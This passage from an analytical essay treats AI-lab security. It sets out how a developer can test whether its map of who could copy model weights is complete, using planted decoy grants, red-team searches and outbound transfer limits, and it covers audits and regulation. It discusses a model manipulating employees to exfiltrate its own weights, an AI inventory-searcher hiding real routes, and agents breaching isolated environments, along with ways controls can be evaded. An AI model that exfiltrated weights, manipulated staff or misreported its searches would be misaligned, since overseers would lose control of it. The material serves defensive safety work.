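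The recommended version uses the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, this takes the total number of routes that *k* searches found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one search found. In the example, 30 routes appeared on only one list, which gives 70 + 30/2 = 85. That means 15 routes are missing, whereas the other formula gives five from the same two lists. With only two searches there is little reason to trust either estimate, so a developer should run at least four.

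*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributed low estimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and proposed a correction based on experience. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to adjusting new estimates by the errors of old ones, and its data confirmed them. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reviewed a decade of work and found that most evaluations recommended the same jackknife version, but that the field still needed experience of using it in practice.

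Access routes are probably harder to count than defects in a 17-page document, because a company's permissions change daily, while the inspectors all read the same text. If one team searches in March and another in May, some routes will have opened or closed in between. The developer can avoid this by giving every team the same day's export of settings and code, but if the export omits a system, every team will miss the routes through that system.

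### Planting grants for the inventory to find

The developer can measure how often its inventory misses something by planting items and counting how many the people compiling the inventory find. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. Someone plants defects in a program, and a tester then looks for both planted and real ones. The share of planted defects found indicates the share of real defects found. If the tester finds 40 of 50 planted defects and 20 real ones, the program should have about 20 × 50 / 40 = 25 real defects in total.

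To test a map this way, a few people create unlisted access and see whether the next inventory finds it. The access has to be harmless, since a planted route to the real weights would create the danger the map is meant to reveal. It can lead to a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the same size, labels and storage settings as a checkpoint. The testers should create the grants on different dates and through the usual tools, because an inventory team would easily find 300 new permissions that all date from one weekend. They should keep the list of planted grants out of the systems that the inventory reads. If an AI model runs the search and can tell which grants are planted, it could report every one and still omit a real route.

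Suppose the inventory finds all 300 grants. Let *p* be its chance of missing a grant of the planted kind. If each miss is independent, the chance of finding all *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

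*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the inventory misses none of 300 randomly sampled grants, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%, by the rule of three. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit is an upper bound, so the true miss rate could be far lower. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no one in a trial experienced, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. Overestimating the miss rate in this way is acceptable for a safety claim.

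It is less certain that the trials are independent. If somebody adds 300 accounts to one unlisted group, the inventory will find all of them or none, so the result is worth little more than one trial. If 300 grants are instead spread evenly across the five ways of gaining permissions described earlier, each way is tested only 60 times. Even if the inventory finds every grant, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one way is about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% for each way would take about 1,500 grants in total.

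Even then, the result applies only to grants like those planted. John Musa and colleagues objected to Mills's method because planted defects are hard to make realistic and are much easier to find than natural ones. The same objection applies to access, because the people planting grants can only create routes they have thought of, and the most worrying routes may be those that nobody at the company has thought of.

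The error could be large. Suppose the inventory also finds 20 real unlisted grants. If it finds 99% of such grants, the expected number still missing is about 0.2. If real grants are harder to find than planted ones and it finds only half, about 20 are still missing. The developer can make planted grants more realistic by modeling them on omissions that earlier reviews found by accident.

### Asking a team to find an unlisted route

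An independent team can look for routes that nobody has thought of. The team gets an employee's ordinary access, the system documentation, a time limit and a decoy target to reach, but not the map. It shouldn't report to the person who maintains the map. To test the single-employee argument, the team should work from one employee's account at a time, with whatever help the company's AI agents could give, because outsiders' failure to break in shows little about what staff can do.

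If the team reaches the decoy by an unlisted route, the map is incomplete. If it finds no such route, the result is harder to interpret. When a drug trial finds no cases of a particular harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for it, how many patients took part and for how long. The equivalent questions for a search are how skilled the team was, what access it had and how long it spent.

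Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that an unlisted route for one person exists, and *d* the chance that the team would find such a route. After a failed search, the probability is

*q*′ = *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*)

If the developer started with even odds (*q* = 0.5) and the team finds 80% of such routes (*d* = 0.8), a failed search reduces the probability to 17%. If the team finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%, and the developer has learned little. The developer can estimate *d* by planting a few routes for the team to find. If the team finds six out of eight, it probably finds around three-quarters of routes of that difficulty.

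The length of the search has a similar effect. If the team has a constant daily chance of finding a route and needs ten days on average, it will miss the route 61% of the time in a five-day search and 5% of the time in a 30-day search. Hard routes take longer to find, so average times from easy planted routes will make a short search look better than it is. The team's skill and tools also matter. If Cathedral had stopped before it deployed AI agents against Anthropic's business systems, it would have reported a failed search, even though a better-equipped team could have got into those systems.

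The choice of starting accounts also limits the conclusion. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and the team tries 100 of their accounts, chosen at random. If the team never reaches the decoy, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, or 60 employees who might succeed. *Missing data as data* argues that finding no cases is stronger evidence of absence when the sample includes almost everybody. But if only one employee had a route, the team would need to try 1,900 accounts for a 95% chance of including that employee's. The team would do better to choose accounts by role, starting with administrators and people who can change pipelines, and to use the access graph to check every employee.

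Repeating the search helps if something about it changes. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence, states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. Four searches by teams with the same training and tools may all miss a route that a former storage engineer might find if given a week.

### How quickly results expire

All these results describe the systems on the day of the test. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) observes that access policies tend to deteriorate as an organisation changes, and that companies rarely update them to remove unused permissions. Fabbri and LeFevre note that trainee doctors and medical students in hospitals may move departments as often as once a week.

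A developer can estimate how long its own test results stay valid. Suppose it makes 500 changes to permissions and pipelines a week, and one change in 5,000 opens an unlisted route that one person could use alone. New routes would then appear at a rate of 0.1 a week. If the map was complete on the day of the test, the chance that it still has no such gap after *t* weeks is *e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, which is 90% after one week, 67% after four and 27% after 13. For most of the year, an annual test would therefore provide almost no evidence that the map is still complete.

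The rate at which gaps open is difficult to estimate. The developer can take the gaps that repeated tests find and use change records to work out when each one opened. The estimate will be too low if the tests miss gaps. Some events should also invalidate a test result immediately, such as a new cloud supplier, a new release pipeline or a merger of two teams.

A company can repeat some tests more often than others. Software can match logs every day, but a serious team search takes weeks of skilled work. Planting 25 grants a month would spread the work of planting 300 over a year, but the oldest results would describe an outdated inventory. Using only the last three months leaves 75 grants and an upper limit of about 4%. A developer whose systems change quickly has to plant more grants to get the same assurance.

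### Tests that reach informal authority

Most of these tests examine permissions, so they reveal little about people who have influence without access. Logs come closest to showing such influence. Fabbri and LeFevre noticed that some colleagues worked together although no database recorded it. By inferring these groups from other data, they could explain more accesses. An analyst could similarly look for readers whose approvals always go together. That might lead to Omar, but only if someone then asks those readers whom they consult.

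Two interviewers could each list the customs they hear about, then use capture-recapture to estimate from the overlap how many customs both missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because an employee who is afraid to mention a habit to one interviewer will be afraid to mention it to the other. Nobody can plant informal influence to test whether the mapping finds it. The closest substitute is the drill described earlier, in which a senior person makes an improper request.

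A search team can test influence directly if its rules allow it to approach staff. It could ask a reader to approve an unusual copy of the decoy, or visit the night shift to see whether security keys are still plugged in. The team should report how the route worked without naming the staff who let the team through.

| Kind of gap | Matching logs | Comparing searches | Planting grants | Independent team |
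|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted route that people use | Finds it if the logs cover the whole route | Estimates how many all searches missed | Measures how often the inventory misses similar routes | May find it |
| Unlisted route that nobody has used | Misses it | Estimates how many all searches missed | Measures how often the inventory misses similar routes | May find it |
| Route through a system absent from the inventory | Finds it only if another system logs the access | Misses it if every search omits the system | Reveals it only if someone plants a grant there | May find it |
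| Unknown software flaw | Finds it only after someone uses it and leaves a trace | Rarely finds it | Misses it | May find it with enough skill and time |
| Listed access that nobody uses | Finds it for the period the logs cover | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Customary exception | Finds it if two records disagree | Estimates a minimum if the searches include interviews | Misses it | May find it by watching how staff work |
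| Influence over approvers | Gives hints at most | Estimates a minimum if the searches include interviews | Misses it | May find it if the team can ask staff for approvals |

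## Using the map in a safety case

A developer has evidence about its map when an inventory finds every planted grant or a search team fails to find any unlisted route. To turn this evidence into an argument, the developer has to state exactly what it claims about the map and which findings would make it withdraw the claim. It also has to decide how far its safety case can depend on a map that may still have gaps.

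### The completeness claim and its five parts

Suppose Ines's employer wants to claim that on 1 October no employee acting alone could have copied the weights of its newest model, even with the help of every AI agent running on that model. Dassanayake and colleagues write safety cases in a notation from 1998 called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, and evidence is the data that supports it. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim. Here the argument is that if five smaller claims are all true, any one-person route would have been found.

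| Smaller claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary takes in every copy of the weights and every system that controls one | Inventory of copies, matched with storage bills and cloud contracts | A copy or controlling system outside the boundary, such as a forgotten checkpoint |
| The developer searched every system inside the boundary | Dated exports of settings and code; results of planted grants | A system with no export, or more missed grants than the developer allowed for in advance |
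| The developer calculated effective access correctly | Access graph that a second team recalculated with different software | A working route that the exports contain but the graph omits |
| The developer considered informal authority | Interviews; drills; a calculation in which managers control their staff's approvals | One person who can obtain both approvals |
| The developer catches changes | Record of each change and of how soon a recalculation followed | A change that opened a one-person route and went unnoticed for longer than the stated time |

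Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case should be defensible. The last column helps because a critic knows what to look for and the developer can't redefine success after a bad result.

Some of these findings are more serious than others. If a tester working alone copies the decoy by a route that would also work on the real weights, the main claim is false. If the developer forgot to export one system, the claim loses its support but may still be true, because that system may contain no such route. The developer could decide in advance to stop relying on the claim immediately in the first case and to allow itself a week to search the system in the second.

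The claim about informal authority is the weakest of the five, because the employer can't show that it found everyone like Omar, whose opinion most of the authorised readers follow. Dassanayake and colleagues state the conditions that must hold for an argument to work, which they call "side warrants". One here is that the two approvers decide for themselves. Another is that no step towards the weights depends on somebody lacking a permission, because the access graph could miss such a step. A reader of the safety case can then see which assumptions to question.

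Because the argument needs all five claims, small doubts about each add up. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%. To keep the total to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the average doubt to 0.2%. A false claim doesn't always mean a missing route, so these totals are upper limits on the chance of a gap. Work on the most doubtful claims can reduce the total most. If there is a 10% chance that the boundary is wrong, perfecting the graph calculation will barely improve the case.

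The claim also needs a date and conditions under which it lapses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The employer's claim could lapse after any event that would invalidate its test results, or if the nightly recalculation fails to run.

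### Testing the claim against a risk limit

Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million a year as an example of a limit on the probability that a model exfiltrates its own weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a one-person route is missing from the map and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance each year that the model uses it. Both inputs are invented. The contribution to the yearly risk is

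0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. Other inputs give very different results.

| Chance that a route is missing | Yearly chance that the model uses it | Yearly risk | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
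| 1% | Certain | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Even the second and third rows use up the whole limit, which also has to cover software attacks and the manipulation of two employees. If the developer allotted a tenth of the limit to gaps in the map, the estimate from the original inputs would be 100 times that share.

The last row shows a problem with the single-employee argument, which was meant to hold however persuasive the model was. If the map may have a gap, the developer has to estimate the model's persuasiveness, because it affects how likely the model is to exploit the gap. The last row applies to a developer that still assumes the model can manipulate any employee, and that it would find the gap and try to use it.

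Showing that the chance of use is low would take extensive testing. As an example of a strict test, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest showing with 99% confidence that a model succeeds in less than 0.1% of attempts at each manipulation task. That would take about 4,600 attempts per task without a single success, and realistic attempts require human participants. The result would also apply only to each attempt, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt that made 1,000 independent attempts a year would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once that year.

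Reducing the chance of a missing route also takes a lot of work. Suppose the systems contain ten one-person routes when the inventory begins, and the developer closes each one it finds. To have only a 1% chance of missing any of them, it must have about a 0.1% chance of missing each one. To demonstrate that rate, the developer would have to plant about 3,000 grants and find them all. Demonstrating a 0.1% chance of missing any route would take about 30,000.

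No developer could confirm a risk of one in a million a year from its own record, since that would take about three million years without an incident. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem when it published guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now, the calculation is more useful for comparing repairs than for certifying that a model is safe. For example, a second barrier that stops 95% of attempts to use a route missing from the map would reduce the risk as much as a twentyfold improvement in the map.

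### Making a bounded claim

All of this assumes that a developer can say something credible about routes it hasn't found. The main objection to a completeness claim is that it can't, because a search can only cover the kinds of route people have thought of, in the systems they remembered to list. This objection is stronger for AI developers than for aircraft engineers, who can't prove the absence of unknown faults either but can learn from the records of millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable record of attempts to reach their weights.

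The objection is correct about proof, and the developer can respond by claiming less. A bounded claim for Ines's employer might read:

*On 1 October, no employee could have copied the weights alone by any sequence of steps visible in the settings and code of 20 listed systems. The inventory of those systems found all 300 planted grants. This claim does not cover unknown software flaws, cloud-company staff with physical access to the machines, influence over approvers, or changes after 1 October.*

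The last sentence states the remainder, which is everything the search can't rule out. Another part of the safety case has to deal with each item. For example, the cloud company's hardware protections might address the risk from its technicians, and a rule that refuses all unapproved destinations might limit what a deceived approver can permit. Each item also needs an owner, or the remainder will become a disclaimer that the employer expands whenever a test goes badly. If a tester found a route through a supplier's program, the employer could exclude suppliers' programs instead of closing the route.

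A narrower premise also supports only a narrower conclusion. The bounded claim covers the routes in 20 systems, so on its own it shows only that manipulating one employee is not enough to copy the weights through those routes. A manager who reads it as a statement about the entire company makes what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", the mistake of assessing a simplified part of an organisation and treating the result as if it covered the whole.

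### Limiting what an unknown route can do

The developer can also make an unknown route less harmful by keeping fewer copies of the weights, refusing connections by default, limiting outbound data and delaying transfers. This reply to the objection resembles OpenAI's stated approach since the July incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, intended to reduce the company's dependence on any single safeguard. OpenAI now cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to get out.

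Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the number of places where a route could exist. If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of an unlisted one-person route, 100 copies have a 9.5% chance of at least one such route, while ten copies have a 1% chance. A system that refuses by default rejects every request that no rule explicitly allows, including requests over forgotten connections that no rule covers.

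Outbound limits work because weights are large. A connection of ten gigabits a second can carry the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes. If the exit lets through only ten gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 200 days. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but at half a byte per weight instead of two, the transfer would still take 50 days. The limit has to apply to the exit as a whole, because if each account had its own daily allowance of ten gigabytes, somebody with 20 accounts could export the full model in ten days.

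Slower transfers give responders time to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's activity. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it then expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That hour is too long if someone can copy out the whole model in 27 minutes, but under the daily limit less than half a gigabyte would get out. OpenAI's system monitors models, so it might not react to an employee who moves the files herself. A compulsory wait of, say, three days before any approved transfer would apply to employees too, and would give her colleagues time to question a transfer that a model had persuaded her to make.

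According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's stricter security standards have caused significant costs and delays to its research, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which leaves fewer routes to find.

Each safeguard depends on a smaller map. To limit outbound data, the developer has to know every exit, everyone who can raise the limit and everyone who can carry a drive out of the building. To enforce a delay, it has to know who can shorten the wait. These lists can be wrong too. In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment designed to remain isolated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The monitoring system, a second layer of protection,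 raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

A smaller map is still much easier to check than the full one. Ines's employer may have hundreds of accounts and scripts that could lead to the weights, but perhaps only six network exits and five administrators who can change the limits on those exits. If the employer controls every way out, it doesn't need to know how somebody reached the weights. A tester could spend an afternoon trying to send a large harmless file through each exit.

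The benefit depends on whether the two maps fail independently. If they do, then with the earlier invented inputs, an outbound limit that fails 5% of the time reduces the yearly risk from one in 100,000 to one in two million, which is half the example's maximum risk. But if an identity administrator can reach the weights by an unlisted route and also give herself the power to lift the outbound limit, the limit adds no protection against her. The developer should check whether each person can both reach the weights and lift the limit.

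Outbound limits also protect against only some of the eight sensitive actions. They don't stop an employee from running a dangerous model inside the company or retraining it without its safeguards. A delay can help with release, but the developer still has to rely mainly on the full map to address the running and modifying of models.

### Who could check the claim

The full map would help a model or a spy choose a target, so it should include an entry for itself that names the few people allowed to read it. A developer could also test how much of the map its models already know. Dassanayake and colleagues would like tests of whether a model knows its company's structure, the staff's administrative privileges and the location of its own weights. They expect developers to write these tests themselves and keep them private, because the questions would reveal sensitive information.

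The developer's staff can see everything, but they may overlook the same things as the people who drew the map, and they work for a company that wants to deploy the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The committee faces less pressure to release the model, though its members would need expert help to judge an access graph.

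Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential material. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They call the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

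A completeness claim is hard to audit at the lower levels. If the employer hands over exports from 20 systems, the auditor can recalculate the smallest sufficient group and catch errors in the third of the five smaller claims. She can't check the boundary unless she also gets evidence that the employer didn't select, such as invoices sent to her directly by cloud companies. An honest employer that has forgotten a system will probably cooperate. To detect an employer that is hiding a system, she would need a kind of assurance auditors can't yet provide.

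Every auditor who sees the map is another person a model could deceive, so each should see only as much of it as the work requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, AI could summarise information that is too sensitive to share. The first option suits an access map better because the auditor has to follow individual routes, and a summary might leave out an important one.

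Auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. The public version could include the date of the claim, the kinds of system inside the boundary, the test results, the remainder in general terms and the number of open exceptions. The developer should fix one-person routes before publishing anything about them, because attackers who read that one employee could copy the weights alone would know that such a route was worth looking for.

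Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It could define what counts as a route or a necessary permission. But it could not replace an independent auditor, because its founders would be the companies whose claims need checking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

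### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring an access inventory. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Signatories commit to keeping a secure registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, authorising only the people and software that need access, and checking those authorisations at least every six months.

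Together, these commitments amount to an inventory of copies and a list of authorised principals, which is most of a documented map. They don't explicitly require companies to calculate effective access, but one provision suggests it. Companies must run background checks on staff and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to read or change the weights, or access to systems that manage those permissions. To do this, a company has to work out who might reasonably obtain access, a group that, on a strict reading, would include Ines.

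The six-month interval is long for a company whose systems change daily. If one new unlisted one-person route appears every ten weeks on average, the invented rate used earlier, a complete map has a 7% chance of still being complete after 26 weeks.

The experts who led the drafting of the code describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers. A signatory may replace a listed security measure with another if it explains how the replacement achieves the same objective. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report must describe the company's security measures and how they meet its security goal, but it need not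 include the registry or the list of authorised people.

California's SB 53 is more general. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). This covers insiders, but the law doesn't require an inventory of copies, a list of people with access or a test of either. A developer could comply by describing its two-party approvals without counting the people who can bypass them.

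The same section lets developers redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. A developer could publish a claim of limited scope and withhold the details that would help an attacker. The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might struggle to rely on that exception if it announced that no single employee could copy its weights after its own testers had found one who could. The claim would be easier to defend if the developer dated it and stated what it didn't cover.

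Compliance documents may also leave out the models that matter most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models. It covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and exclude both internal and external deployment. A developer could follow either document without claiming anything about who can copy a finished model during the weeks when only its own staff use it.
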